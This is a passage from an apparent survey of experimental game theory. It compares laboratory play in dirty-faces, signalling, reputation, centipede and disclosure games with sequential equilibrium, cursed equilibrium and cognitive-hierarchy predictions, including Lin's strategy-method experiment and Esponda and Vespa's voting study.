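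To remove the extra equilibria, Chan and Ralph Bayer multiplied all payoffs by 0.8 in each later period, so that delay costs money. In 2004 they ran the game at the University of Adelaide with 42 students in fixed pairs and 48 in fixed groups of three, each playing 14 rounds. Each face was dirty with probability 2/3. In period 1 a correct claim earned 100 cents and a wrong one lost 400, so a blind guess lost 67 cents on average. The instructions called the types X and O instead of dirty and clean.

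| What the player sees | Period | Decisions | Should claim in equilibrium | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players: clean face | 1 | 123 | all | 94% |
| Two players: dirty face | 1 | 391 | none | 21% |
| Two players: dirty face | 2 | 170 | all | 62% |
| Three players: two clean faces | 1 | 48 | all | 92% |
| Three players: one clean, one dirty | 1 | 280 | none | 39% |
| Three players: one clean, one dirty | 2 | 60 | all | 58% |
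| Three players: two dirty faces | 1 | 320 | none | 24% |
| Three players: two dirty faces | 2 | 145 | none | 21% |
| Three players: two dirty faces | 3 | 56 | all | 36% |

Nearly everyone succeeded when they could work out their own face from the announcement and the faces they saw, but far fewer did when they had to interpret someone else's silence. The extra equilibria do not seem to explain Weber's result for pairs, because Chan's rates on Weber's two measures (86% and 56%) were almost the same as Weber's. For groups of three, however, Bayer and Chan (2009), in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*, found that play agreed with equilibrium more often after they removed the extra equilibria. They attribute a considerable part of the deviations from equilibrium to a lack of common knowledge of rationality.

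The table only weakly supports Chan's suggestion that people who manage two steps of reasoning can also manage three. He based it on the similar shares of players who followed the equilibrium plan: 52% of those who saw one clean and one dirty face, and 55% of those who saw two dirty faces. But he also counted a player as following the plan if she waited correctly until somebody else ended the game. Only about 20 of the 176 successes among players who saw two dirty faces involved a claim in period 3.

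He also thought that larger groups do worse because each player has more people to doubt. Yet players who saw exactly one dirty face claimed in period 2 at similar rates in groups of two and three (62% and 58%). The main difference was in period 1, when 39% of those in groups of three made a losing guess, compared with 21% in pairs. Doubts about others cannot justify that guess, because its expected payoff is negative whatever they do.

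A failure to claim in period 2 could violate any of the three requirements. Chan shows that, with these payoffs, a player who sees a dirty face should claim in period 2 unless she thinks that a partner who saw a clean face would have waited more than half the time. Such partners waited only 6% of the time, so a player with that belief would violate mutual consistency. A cursed player could instead expect the right behaviour but learn too little from the silence. She would put probability 1 − χ/3 on her face being dirty, and would keep waiting if χ were above 0.6, because a claim pays only if that probability is at least 80%. A player could also fail to claim by mistake.

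Players improved slightly with experience. In the first seven rounds, 60% of players in pairs who saw a dirty face followed the equilibrium plan until the game ended, compared with 65% in the last seven. The feedback was poor because a player who never claimed got 0 whether her face was dirty or clean, and the experimenters never told subjects their own types. A player who wrongly distrusted her partner's silence could do so for all 14 rounds without seeing the payoff she had missed.

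### Signalling

In a signalling game, an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver responds. In a *pooling* equilibrium every type of sender chooses the same message, so the receiver's beliefs after any other message are off-path. Theorists have proposed ways of choosing among such equilibria, and *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (Brandts and Holt, 1993) tested whether subjects follow them.

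Fong and colleagues analyse two of their games, which they call BH 3 and BH 4. The sender is type 1 or type 2 with equal probability and sends I or S. The receiver then chooses C, D or E. Each cell below gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | BH 3: C | BH 3: D | BH 3: E | BH 4: C | BH 4: D | BH 4: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 sends I | 45, 30 | 15, 0 | 30, 15 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | 50, 35 |
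| Type 1 sends S | 30, 90 | 0, 15 | 45, 15 | 45, 90 | 15, 15 | 100, 30 |
| Type 2 sends I | 30, 30 | 0, 45 | 30, 15 | 30, 30 | 30, 45 | 30, 0 |
| Type 2 sends S | 45, 0 | 15, 30 | 30, 15 | 45, 0 | 0, 30 | 0, 15 |

Both games have a sequential equilibrium in which both types send I, and another in which both send S. In each equilibrium, the receiver answers the expected message with C and the unexpected one with D, which keeps the sender from deviating.

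The *intuitive criterion* of In-Koo Cho and Kreps rejects pooling on S. Type 2 gets 45 in that equilibrium and could never get more than 30 from I. Only type 1 could gain by switching to I, so a receiver who sees I should conclude that the sender is type 1. She would then choose C in BH 3 and E in BH 4. Type 1 would switch, because he would get 45 instead of 30 in BH 3 and 50 instead of 45 in BH 4. The criterion therefore predicts that all senders choose I in both games.

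In the later rounds, 97% of type 1 senders sent I in BH 3, while 100% sent S in BH 4. Among type 2 senders, 46% sent I in BH 3 and 44% did in BH 4. Subjects therefore did not fully settle on a pooling equilibrium in either game, and in BH 4 they leaned towards the one that the criterion rejects.

Brandts and Holt explained this by supposing that receivers start out naive and think the two types are equally likely regardless of the message. Such a receiver always chooses C. Type 1 then gets 45 from I and 30 from S in BH 3, and 30 from I and 45 from S in BH 4.

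CSE predicts that each pooling equilibrium exists only if χ is low enough. *Supplemental Appendix of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2025) shows that a receiver who sees S prefers C to D if she thinks the sender is type 1 with probability at least 2/7. Pooling on I requires her to answer S with D, so her belief after S must be at most 2/7. But a cursed receiver's belief is always at least χ times her prior of 1/2, so this equilibrium exists only if χ/2 ≤ 2/7, or χ ≤ 4/7. By the same reasoning, pooling on S with D as the answer to I requires a belief of at most 1/3, and so a χ of at most 2/3.

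When χ is above 2/3, each game has one CSE in which nobody randomises, and in it the receiver always chooses C. In BH 3, type 1 sends I and type 2 sends S. In BH 4, both types send S. These equilibria correctly predict that type 1 senders change their message between the games and that type 2 senders do not. They also predict that all type 2 senders choose S, but only a little over half did.

One reason may be that type 2 senders in BH 4 get 30 from I whatever the receiver does, but either 45 or nothing from S, so a cautious sender could prefer I without misjudging the receivers. In BH 3, experience may be responsible. If only type 2 senders chose S, receivers would eventually notice and answer S with D, making I the better choice for type 2 senders.

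Part of this pattern could come from senders' wrong beliefs rather than from receivers failing to infer types from messages. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to choose C, D or E at random. As type 1, he expects 30 from I and 25 from S in BH 3, and 27 from I and 53 from S in BH 4, so he also switches from I to S. As type 2, however, he would switch from S in BH 3 to I in BH 4, which the subjects did not do.

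*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* studies markets where firms know their own value better than investors do and can burn money to signal it. Equilibrium dominance, the principle behind the intuitive criterion, often predicted behavior poorly when another sequential equilibrium was better for the players. Behavior depended on how much a more valuable firm could earn by abandoning the equilibrium and successfully signalling its type.

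### Reputation

Signals can also build up over time, as in an entry game run by Jung and colleagues (1994). A monopolist, who is strong with probability 1/3, faces eight potential entrants in turn. An entrant gets 95 from staying out, 80 if the monopolist fights her and 150 if he gives in, so she enters only if she thinks the chance of a fight is at most 11/14, or about 79%. A strong monopolist gains by fighting. A weak one gets 70 from fighting and 160 from giving in, but 300 whenever an entrant stays out, so early on he benefits from fighting to appear strong.

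In the sequential equilibrium, the first four entrants stay out, and entry begins in period 5. The weak monopolist then fights about half the time, which leaves the next entrant uncertain. Fong and colleagues show that cursed entrants learn too little from each fight, so a weak monopolist's reputation grows more slowly and they enter sooner. By their formula, entry begins in period 2 if χ is 0.5 and in period 1 if χ is 1.

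In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested the same logic with a lending game in which a borrower met a series of lenders. Some borrowers earned more by repaying and others by keeping the money, but those who gained from default could repay early loans to look trustworthy and then default near the end. Experienced subjects behaved much as sequential equilibrium predicts, if the analysis allows for what Camerer and Weigelt called a homemade prior. This is the subjects' own belief that some borrowers would repay even when the experimenter's payoffs rewarded default.

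With this adjustment, all three requirements hold. The lenders reason correctly about a population that differs from the one the experimenter described. But the evidence for the homemade prior comes from the choices it is meant to explain. The lenders might instead have understood the borrowers' preferences but wrongly predicted what the selfish ones would do, which would violate mutual consistency.

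The two kinds of error could also offset each other. In the entry game, suppose entrants think that 45% of monopolists will always fight, instead of the 1/3 the experimenter announced. Without cursedness, entry would begin in period 6 instead of period 5, but cursedness moves it earlier. An experimenter who saw entry begin in period 5 could conclude that entrants were playing the equilibrium, even though neither their prior nor their updating matched the theory's assumptions.

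### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players move in turn, and each either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) used a version with four moves. Taking at the first move gives player 1 $0.40 and player 2 $0.10. Each pass doubles both shares and swaps who can take the larger one. If both players pass every time, player 1 gets $6.40 and player 2 gets $1.60. Player 2 should take at the last move, because $3.20 is more than $1.60. Player 1 should therefore take just before that, and by the same reasoning, player 1 should take at the first move.

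Only 7% of player 1s did so. The share was 1% in a game with six moves and 15% in a four-move game with stakes four times as high.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by treating the game as one of incomplete information, in which a few players are altruists who always pass. Selfish players can then gain by passing early and being mistaken for altruists. For example, if a selfish player who can take $1.60 passes instead, she gets $0.80 if her opponent takes next and at least $6.40 if her opponent passes. Passing therefore pays more on average if the opponent will pass with probability above 1/7, and the same is true at every move except the last.

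The next table gives the sequential equilibrium of the four-move game when 5% of players are altruists, close to the share that McKelvey and Palfrey estimated.

| Move | Share who take in equilibrium with 5% altruists | Share who took in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7% |
| 2 | 65% | 38% |
| 3 | 86% | 65% |
| 4 | 86% | 75% |

The equilibrium correctly predicts that taking becomes more common as the pot grows, but subjects passed considerably more often than it implies. Passing was mostly profitable, because after each of the first three moves the next player passed at least a quarter of the time, well above the 1/7 needed to make passing worthwhile. Player 1s who took $0.40 immediately, as the equilibrium for selfish players prescribes, earned less on average than they would have by passing.

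Early passing is weak evidence that anyone reasons badly. A player might pass because she correctly expects others to pass, because she thinks some are altruists, or because, like a level-1 player, she thinks they choose at random and will pass half the time. Passing at the last move is more informative. A quarter of the players who got there passed, taking $1.60 instead of $3.20. Since no moves followed, beliefs about the opponent can't explain that choice, and these players were either generous or mistaken.

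Subjects played ten games, each against a new opponent, and took somewhat earlier in the later games. This moved play towards equilibrium, although most games still lasted beyond the first move.

### Voluntary disclosure

Theory predicts that people with verifiable private information will disclose it even if it is only moderately favourable. Suppose three workers produce 300, 200 and 100, and employers pay anyone who stays silent the average output of the silent workers. Disclosure costs 20. If nobody discloses, each worker earns 200, so the best worker discloses and earns 280. The middle worker would then earn 150 by staying silent, so he discloses and earns 180. Only the worst worker stays silent, and employers can infer that he produces 100.

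Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) report in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* that subjects in their earlier experiment disclosed only slightly more than half the time, while equilibrium predicted 83.3%. Workers with less favourable information disclosed less often. In the paper's example, the middle worker gains from disclosing only if the best worker discloses too. If the best worker stays silent, the middle worker earns 200 by staying silent and 180 by disclosing. The middle worker therefore has to predict the best worker's choice, while the best worker can decide without predicting anyone else's.

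The new experiment made forecasting easier in two ways. In some treatments, subjects had five minutes to decide, and could see everyone's current choice and change their own as often as they liked. Only the final choices counted, and any last-second change added time to the clock. Other treatments lowered the cost of disclosure, so that one silent worker could no longer stop the rest from disclosing. Both changes raised disclosure, although the statistical evidence for one of them was weak. With both changes together, 95% of subjects disclosed. When subjects could watch each other, they also tended to disclose in the order that theory predicts.

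In this game, a formula replaces the employers, and workers know each other's productivity, so nobody has to infer anything from an action. The low rate of disclosure in the standard version therefore suggests wrong forecasts or noise. A lasting dislike of disclosing is an unlikely cause, since it would have lowered the 95% figure too. But the screens also showed subjects what each choice would pay, so the improvement may be partly due to easier arithmetic.

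Other disclosure experiments do test inference. Benndorf and colleagues describe one by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) in which human receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who said nothing. This gave senders with unfavorable information reason to stay silent, and feedback brought both sides closer to equilibrium. In an earlier experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), sellers disclosed more over 16 to 22 rounds, but disclosure remained incomplete.

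### Four explanations for one choice

A player who departs from the sequential equilibrium may have misjudged how others behave, drawn the wrong conclusion from their actions, made a random error, or wanted something other than the money offered. Comparing choices within one experiment can make some of these explanations less likely. The two-player dirty-faces data allow this comparison because the subjects' average behaviour shows how much each kind of mistake reduced earnings.

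Players who saw a clean face and failed to claim at once lost about 37 cents on average, while those who saw a dirty face and failed to claim in period 2 lost about 66 cents. If subjects made random errors, and made them less often when they cost more, as in AQRE, the first mistake should have been more common. Instead, 6% made the first and 38% made the second. Random error may have contributed, but subjects seem to have found the second decision harder.

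Dislike of losses alone is also an unlikely explanation. Given how partners actually behaved, a player who saw a dirty face and reached period 2 should have been about 97% sure that her own face was dirty. To refuse the bet at those odds, she would have to count each cent lost as heavily as about seven cents gained. This calculation assumes an average partner, but subjects kept the same partner for all 14 rounds, so someone whose partner had made strange choices would have had good reason to trust his silence less.

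The remaining explanations are wrong beliefs about the partner and wrong inferences from his silence. As in the crisis game, a player's choice does not show which mistake she made, because either one can lead her to wait in period 2.

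## One game played step by step or as a single plan

An experimenter can run the dirty-faces game in two ways. Under the *direct-response method*, players decide each period whether to claim or wait, as Bayer and Chan's subjects did. Under the *strategy method*, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1967, each player commits in advance to a complete plan, and a computer plays the plans against each other. If the game can last five periods, a player who sees a dirty face has six plans: claim in period 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, or always wait. Her plan to claim takes effect unless the other player's plan ends the game sooner, in which case she gets 0.

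These two versions have the same *reduced normal form*, a table of the payoffs from every combination of plans, in which plans that always lead to the same outcomes are merged. Theorists call such games *strategically equivalent*, and these games have the same Nash equilibrium outcomes.

In the dirty-faces game, the equilibrium argument holds whether Ann makes it before the game or after watching Bob wait. If she sees that Bob's face is dirty and plans to claim in period 2, her claim takes effect only if Bob has waited, and he would not have waited if her face were clean.

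Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that a good theory should treat strategically equivalent games alike. Sequential equilibrium does not always do so, but it predicts the same play in both versions of this game.

### Random players with two options or six

The dynamic cognitive hierarchy predicts different play in the two versions because level-0 players choose with equal probability among their available options. If they decide period by period, they have two options and claim in period 1 with probability 1/2, but if they choose among six plans, that probability is 1/6.

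Level-1 players who see a dirty face never claim in either version, so the difference starts at level 2. Ann's plan to claim in period 2 matters only if Bob waits in period 1, so she has to judge how likely her face is to be dirty if he does. A Bob who plays at random is much more likely to wait if he chooses among six plans than if he chooses period by period, which makes his waiting weaker evidence that her face is dirty. The table shows a level-2 Ann's beliefs when each face is dirty with probability 2/3 and levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5.

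| Ann claims in period | Chance that a random Bob has waited, step by step | Same, single plan | Probability that Ann's face is dirty, step by step | Same, single plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4/6 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3/6 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 2/6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

As a result, she is less sure of her face in the single-plan version, which is a reason to claim later or not at all. But she also learns less from each extra period of silence, which gives her less reason to wait.

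To see which effect wins, compare her plans to claim in periods 2 and 3. Level 1 is 1.5 times as common as level 0, so their expected payoffs are proportional to

δ[(5/6 + 1.5)dα − (5/6)(1 − d)] and δ²[(4/6 + 1.5)dα − (4/6)(1 − d)].

Claiming in period 2 is at least as good if

ᾱ ≥ (5 − 4δ)/(14 − 13δ),

where ᾱ is again the expected gain from a blind guess divided by the expected loss. In the step-by-step version the threshold was (2 − δ)/(8 − 7δ). If δ is 0.6, Ann needs an ᾱ of at least 0.42 to plan a claim in period 2, but only 0.37 to make one step by step. If δ is 0.95, the order reverses and the thresholds are 0.73 and 0.78. At δ = 0.8 both are 0.5.

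*Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* proves that in a five-period game, the thresholds for period 2 cross at δ = 0.8 for every level from 2 up, whatever the distribution of levels. If the game can last longer, the crossing point falls towards 2/3. For period 3 and later in a five-period game, the paper predicts that any player who would claim by that period under a single plan would also do so step by step. In both versions, higher levels never claim later than lower ones.

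### Lin's experiment

The October 2025 version of the paper tests these predictions in an experiment that Po-Hsuan Lin ran with 118 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine. Sixty of them played step by step (the sequential treatment) and 58 chose a single plan (the simultaneous treatment). Each played 12 games of up to five periods in random order, with a new randomly chosen partner each time. The instructions called the faces red and white, and the two faces were never both white.

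A correct claim in period 1 earned 100 points, worth $2, and a wrong one lost between 250 and 667 points, depending on the game. Lin also tried to give subjects the same information after each game whether they played step by step or chose a plan. Those who chose plans saw their partner's exact plan only if the partner had planned to claim no later than they had. Otherwise they learned only that the partner's plan was later.

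To predict from the theory how large the difference between treatments should be, a researcher must know how common each level is. Lin therefore fitted the model to Bayer and Chan's data, which gave a mean level of 1.269, and used this to choose six combinations of δ and ᾱ. Each combination appeared in two of the 12 games, and the two games had different probabilities of a dirty face.

Two combinations of δ and ᾱ were *diagnostic games*, in which level-2 players should behave differently in the two treatments. With δ = 0.6 and ᾱ = 0.45, they should claim in period 2 when playing step by step but not when choosing a plan. With δ = 0.95 and ᾱ = 0.8, they should claim in period 2 when choosing a plan but not when playing step by step. In the other four combinations, the *control games*, each level from 1 up should make the same period-2 choice in both treatments. Only level 0 differs, because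 a random player who has waited once claims in period 2 with probability 1/2 when playing step by step and 1/5 when choosing a plan.

In the game with δ = 0.6 and ᾱ = 0.45, a mean level of 1.269 puts 28% of players at level 0, 36% at level 1, 23% at level 2 and 14% higher. When the game is played step by step, 86% of those who see a dirty face wait in period 1 (half of level 0 and everyone else). Half of the remaining level-0 players and everyone from level 2 up then claim in period 2. They are 43% of the original group, so the predicted share of waiting players who claim is 43/86, or 50%. When players instead choose a single plan, 95% wait in period 1. Only the players above level 2 and a sixth of level 0 plan to claim in period 2. They are 18% of the original group, so the predicted share is 19%.

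### What the subjects did

The treatments hardly differed when subjects saw a clean face, with 84.5% claiming in period 1 of the sequential treatment and 81.1% planning to in the simultaneous one. When subjects saw a dirty face, 31.3% and 26.3%, respectively, made the losing guess in period 1. The large difference came in period 2, when 60.0% of those who had waited once claimed in the sequential treatment and 22.3% in the simultaneous one. Equilibrium predicts that all of them claim in both treatments.

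Always waiting was the most common plan among subjects who saw a dirty face. Lin gives its share as 36.7% in the text, but the paper's count of 187 out of 548 plans makes it 34.1%. Subjects in the sequential treatment did not choose whole plans, so the comparable figure of 13.9% comes from multiplying the shares who waited in each period.

The next table compares predictions with results for each game. All figures are for players who saw a dirty face and waited in period 1. Lin reports the predicted differences, and the predicted shares follow from the same distribution of levels.

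| Game | Claimed in period 2, step by step: predicted / found | Claimed in period 2, single plan: predicted / found | Difference in points: predicted / found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic: δ = 0.6, ᾱ = 0.45 | 50% / 56% | 19% / 26% | +31.15 / +30.77 |
| Diagnostic: δ = 0.95, ᾱ = 0.8 | 24% / 67% | 43% / 24% | −18.93 / +42.94 |
| Control: δ = 0.6, ᾱ = 0.8 | 50% / 79% | 43% / 36% | +7.4 / +42.9 |
| Control: δ = 0.8, ᾱ = 0.45 | 24% / 54% | 19% / 13% | +4.8 / +40.9 |
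| Control: δ = 0.8, ᾱ = 0.8 | 50% / 54% | 43% / 19% | +7.4 / +35.1 |
| Control: δ = 0.95, ᾱ = 0.45 | 8% / 47% | 5% / 17% | +3.3 / +30.3 |

The experiment supports the claim that strategically equivalent games can produce different behaviour. The difference is large, and it is statistically significant and has the same sign in all six games. The theory predicts this direction in five of them.

The results do not support the theory's account of where the gap comes from. The theory predicted that level-2 players would create a large gap in one diagnostic game and reverse it in the other, and that the control games would show almost none. Instead, the gap was between 30 and 43 points in every game. The close match in the first row is therefore weak evidence for the theory, because a constant gap of about 37 points would fit that row nearly as well and the other five much better.

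Most of the model's error is in the sequential treatment, where in all six games more subjects claimed in period 2 than the model predicted. With δ = 0.95 and ᾱ = 0.8, the model predicts that level-2 players will wait for another period of silence before they claim. But across the sequential treatment, players who saw a dirty face claimed in only 14 of their 69 decisions in periods 3 to 5. Most of those who did not claim after one period of silence never claimed.

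The theory is somewhat better at predicting how payoffs affect play within each treatment. For each value of δ, raising ᾱ increased the share who claimed in period 2 or left it about the same. More patient players should claim less often, but the shares did not fall steadily as δ rose. A model of noisy choice would also predict that subjects respond to the reward, so this response is not evidence for the cognitive hierarchy in particular.

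Lin fits several models to the choices and concludes that the gap between treatments mainly reflects a failure of mutual consistency, with some contribution from noisy choice and faulty inference. The treatment effects alone would also fit Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium, in which players learn correctly from actions they have seen but neglect what unseen actions would reveal. In step-by-step play, such a player claims in period 2 after watching her partner wait. When she chooses a plan at the start, she has seen no actions. If she is fully cursed, she thinks her face is dirty with probability d however long her partner waits, so she never claims in any of the 12 games.

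Cursed sequential equilibrium has more difficulty, because in that model Ann learns as much from a silence she only imagines as from one she observes.

### How long they took

Lin also recorded how long subjects took to decide after seeing a dirty face. In the sequential treatment, the average fell from 11.3 seconds in period 1 to 7.7 in period 5. In the simultaneous treatment, subjects took longer to choose plans with later claims:

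| Plan | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Claim in period 1 | 11.9 |
| Claim in period 2 | 13.9 |
| Claim in period 3 | 17.6 |
| Claim in period 4 | 21.2 |
| Claim in period 5 | 23.3 |
| Always wait | 14.2 |

Lin takes the quick choice of "always wait" as a sign that subjects were following a simple rule, like level-1 players, who ignore what their partner does. He also suggests that later claims require more steps of reasoning. But in his model higher-level players claim earlier, so the slowest subjects would have to be the less sophisticated ones. Those subjects may just have been unsure or have compared more plans. Response times also don't distinguish the level-1 plan from the equilibrium plan, since subjects took about 14 seconds to choose either.

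### Thirty-two strategies behind six plans

Players who reason only a few steps ahead need not treat the two versions differently. Battigalli, in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* (2026), shows that any difference comes entirely from how the theorist models the random choices of level 0.

The argument depends on the difference between a plan and a full strategy. A full strategy specifies an action for every period, including periods the game would never reach because the player had already claimed. For a given face, a player has two actions in each of five periods, so there are 2⁵ = 32 full strategies. In sixteen of them, the player claims in period 1, and they differ only in what they specify for periods 2 to 5. These sixteen all have the same result, so the reduced normal form merges them into one plan. Applying Battigalli's counting rule to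 the other plans gives the following table.

| Plan | Full strategies behind it | Random choice among 32 strategies | Random choice among 6 plans | Share of Lin's subjects who chose it after seeing a dirty face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in period 1 | 16 | 50% | 17% | 26% |
| Claim in period 2 | 8 | 25% | 17% | 16% |
| Claim in period 3 | 4 | 12.5% | 17% | 10% |
| Claim in period 4 | 2 | 6.25% | 17% | 6% |
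| Claim in period 5 | 1 | 3.1% | 17% | 7% |
| Always wait | 1 | 3.1% | 17% | 34% |

If level-0 players choose among the 32 strategies with equal probability, they claim in period 1 half the time, in period 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, just as they would if they tossed a coin in every period. Higher levels then face the same opponents whether the game is played step by step or as a single plan, and they behave the same way in both. Battigalli proves this for games in which players see all earlier moves, and extends it to games with hidden moves or private information as long as players remember what they knew and did. The prediction changes only when the theorist merges the strategies into six plans and gives each plan the same probability.

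A smaller example shows that this can change a player's choice. Player 1 can stop, which gives both players 2, or let player 2 move. Player 2 then chooses c or d and, after c, chooses a or b. Both players get 7 if she chooses c and then a, and otherwise both get 0. A level-1 player 1 thinks she chooses at random at each step, so he puts the probability of getting 7 at 1/4. He expects 1.75 from letting her move, and stops. If player 2 instead picks one of three plans ("c then a", "c then b" or "d"), with the same payoffs, he thinks each plan has probability 1/3. He then expects 2.33 from letting her move, and does so.

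The cognitive hierarchy model makes the same predictions for two games with the same full normal form, but not always for two games that share only the reduced normal form. The full and reduced forms coincide if nobody moves more than once in any play of the game. The predictions also agree if every plan in the reduced form corresponds to the same number of full strategies.

A gap between treatments is therefore not direct evidence that players reason only a few steps ahead. To explain the gap, the model also has to assume that subjects who choose among plans either pick each plan equally often or imagine others who do. Lin points out that the exact probabilities are not essential, since the model predicts a difference whenever random players behave differently in the two versions. But whether they do depends on how people behave rather than on the structure of the game.

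Subjects in Lin's simultaneous treatment chose among six plans. In the model, no strategic player plans to claim in period 1 after seeing a dirty face, so only level-0 players do. Level-0 players should plan to claim in periods 4 and 5 just as often, and strategic players could only add to those claims. But subjects planned to claim in period 1 in 144 cases, in period 4 in only 34, and in period 5 in only 39. The period-1 claims therefore did not all come from subjects who picked each plan equally often. The decline is closer to the halving pattern in the table, although some of those who claimed in period 1 may have been gambling or have misunderstood the game.

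Battigalli cites evidence in the other direction from Lin and Palfrey's analysis of centipede games, in which subjects who chose plans behaved more as if random opponents chose every plan with equal probability. He thinks equivalent games are still different games, and that theorists should not expect people to play them the same way without a theory of how players reason or learn.

### What this means for the strategy method

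Experimenters like the strategy method because it shows what subjects would do in situations that the game rarely reaches. In Lin's experiment, the simultaneous treatment, which used this method, gave 404 decisions for period 2 after a dirty face, while the sequential treatment gave 210 with two more subjects. The usual justification, that strategically equivalent games have the same Nash equilibria, may be enough for an experiment that tests only Nash equilibrium, but not for one that studies how people depart from it. Lin's simultaneous treatment alone would suggest that more than three-quarters of subjects learn nothing useful from a partner's silence, but most subjects in the sequential treatment acted on it.

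*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons of the two methods. Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed 29 of them in 2011. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. The survey covered many kinds of game, and the cognitive hierarchy predicts a difference in only some of them. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Each moves once, so a plan is the same as a full strategy. Oxoby and McLeish found no significant difference in an experiment with this game.

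The centipede game is a better test because players move several times. A random player with three chances to take the larger share takes it at the first chance with probability 1/2 when deciding step by step (the direct-response method), but 1/4 when choosing among four plans (the strategy method), which are to take at the first, second or third chance, or never. Opponents who expect the lower probability have more reason to pass, so games should last longer under the strategy method. In 2020, Bernardo García-Pola and colleagues compared the methods in four centipede games, with different subjects for each method. Play ended earlier under the direct-response method in the three games where the cognitive hierarchy predicts this, and they found no difference in the fourth, where it predicts none.

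In an experiment with centipede games, Kawagoe and Takizawa found no difference between playing step by step and choosing a single plan. Hu and colleagues suggest that this was because the same subjects played the same game under one method right after the other, and may have repeated their choices.

Hu and colleagues then added the treatment needed to test Battigalli's result. Their 192 subjects at Caltech and UC Irvine played six centipede games, each with six moves, under three methods. In one they played step by step, and in another they chose among four plans. In the third, the *full strategy method*, they chose in advance whether to take or pass at each of their three moves, including any their earlier choices ruled out, which gave them eight possible strategies. The cognitive hierarchy predicts the same behaviour under this method as in step-by-step play.

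On a scale where 1 means the game ended at the first move and 7 means nobody took, games ended on average at 4.00 when subjects chose among plans, 3.86 when they played step by step and 3.86 when they chose full strategies. Games ended significantly later with plans than with either of the other methods, which did not differ significantly from each other. The theory predicts this pattern. Standard game theory cannot explain it, because its only equilibrium outcome in every version is that player 1 takes at once.

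The effect is small, however, at about a seventh of one move. Choosing among plans differed significantly from step-by-step play in only two of the six games, and from full strategies in only one. In one game, subjects also took later with full strategies than step by step, which the theory does not predict. As in Lin's experiment, the researchers had used a calibrated model to pick games with large and small predicted effects, and the predicted sizes were wrong. Choosing plans delayed the end by 0.12 moves in the games with large predicted effects and by 0.17 in those with small ones.

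The order of the treatments is a further reason for caution. Subjects always played step by step last, because that method shows them what their opponents do. By then they had played 12 centipede games without learning the results. If practice changed their behaviour, it could have hidden or created a difference between full strategies and step-by-step play.

The gap in Lin's experiment is much larger, possibly because players in the dirty-faces game have to infer a hidden fact from an opponent's decision to wait. Players in a centipede game have no private information, so they don't face this problem. When the dirty-faces game is played step by step, Ann sees Bob wait before she makes her next choice. When she chooses a plan in advance, she has to imagine that he waited and work out what that would mean. The 2022 version of *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*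 already noted this difference, citing an experiment by Esponda and Vespa on learning from events that people see and events they have to imagine.

Lin's experiment did not include a dirty-faces treatment with full strategies, in which subjects decide at the start whether to claim or wait in each of the five periods. Such a treatment would help to separate the two explanations. If the gap arises because people picture random opponents choosing among plans, about 60% should claim in period 2, as in the sequential treatment. If it arises because people find it hard to learn from a silence they have only imagined, the share should stay near 22%. The small effect in centipede games makes the second explanation more likely, though the two experiments measured different things.

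## Learning from observed and from hypothetical actions

Lin's two treatments differed in what subjects saw and in the options they chose from. Other experimenters have kept the task and payoffs fixed and varied only whether subjects see an informative event before they decide or have to imagine it.

### Voting before or after the others

*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) puts each subject in an election with two computerised voters. A ball is drawn at random from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The subject knows how many balls in the jar are red, but only the computers see the drawn ball. If it is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a probability q, which the subject knows, and red otherwise. The subject earns $2 if the majority votes for the colour of the ball.

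She should vote blue no matter how many balls are red. If the ball is red, the computers give red a majority without her. Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only if the ball is blue. With seven red balls and q = 1/2, she wins the $2 with probability 0.775 if she votes red and 0.925 if she votes blue.

Subjects voted without knowing the computers' votes in the simultaneous treatment and after seeing them in the sequential treatment. Each group played 45 rounds without feedback, with different jars and different values of q. Cohen and Li report that 22% of subjects always voted blue in the simultaneous treatment, while 76% voted blue whenever the computers disagreed in the sequential one.

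Most subjects could therefore interpret the votes once they saw them. The most direct evidence is in an earlier version of the paper, Esponda and Vespa (2012), *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, where 79% of the subjects who had voted correctly in the sequential treatment failed when they went on to vote simultaneously. Detailed feedback over 40 rounds raised the share of correct voters in the simultaneous treatment to only 50%.

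One objection is that mistakes cost less in the simultaneous treatment. With seven red balls and q = 1/2, a vote for red loses 30 cents on average in that treatment, but it loses the full $2 after a subject has seen the computers disagree. If people make fewer random errors when errors cost more, as in AQRE, they would make more mistakes in the simultaneous treatment even if learning from imagined votes were no harder than learning from observed ones.

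The errors were systematic, however. In their *Online Appendix for "Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory"*, Esponda and Vespa compare the votes with two simple rules: vote for the more common colour in the jar, or vote for the colour that each computer is more likely to choose. Of the 79 subjects who voted incorrectly in the simultaneous treatments with and without feedback, 67 followed the rules in at least 90% of the rounds where both gave the same answer. The rules conflict when, for example, there are four red balls and q = 1/4, because the jar is mostly blue but each computer votes red with probability 0.85. In such rounds, some subjects followed the jar, some followed the computers, and several switched between the two.

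### Trading at a known or unknown price

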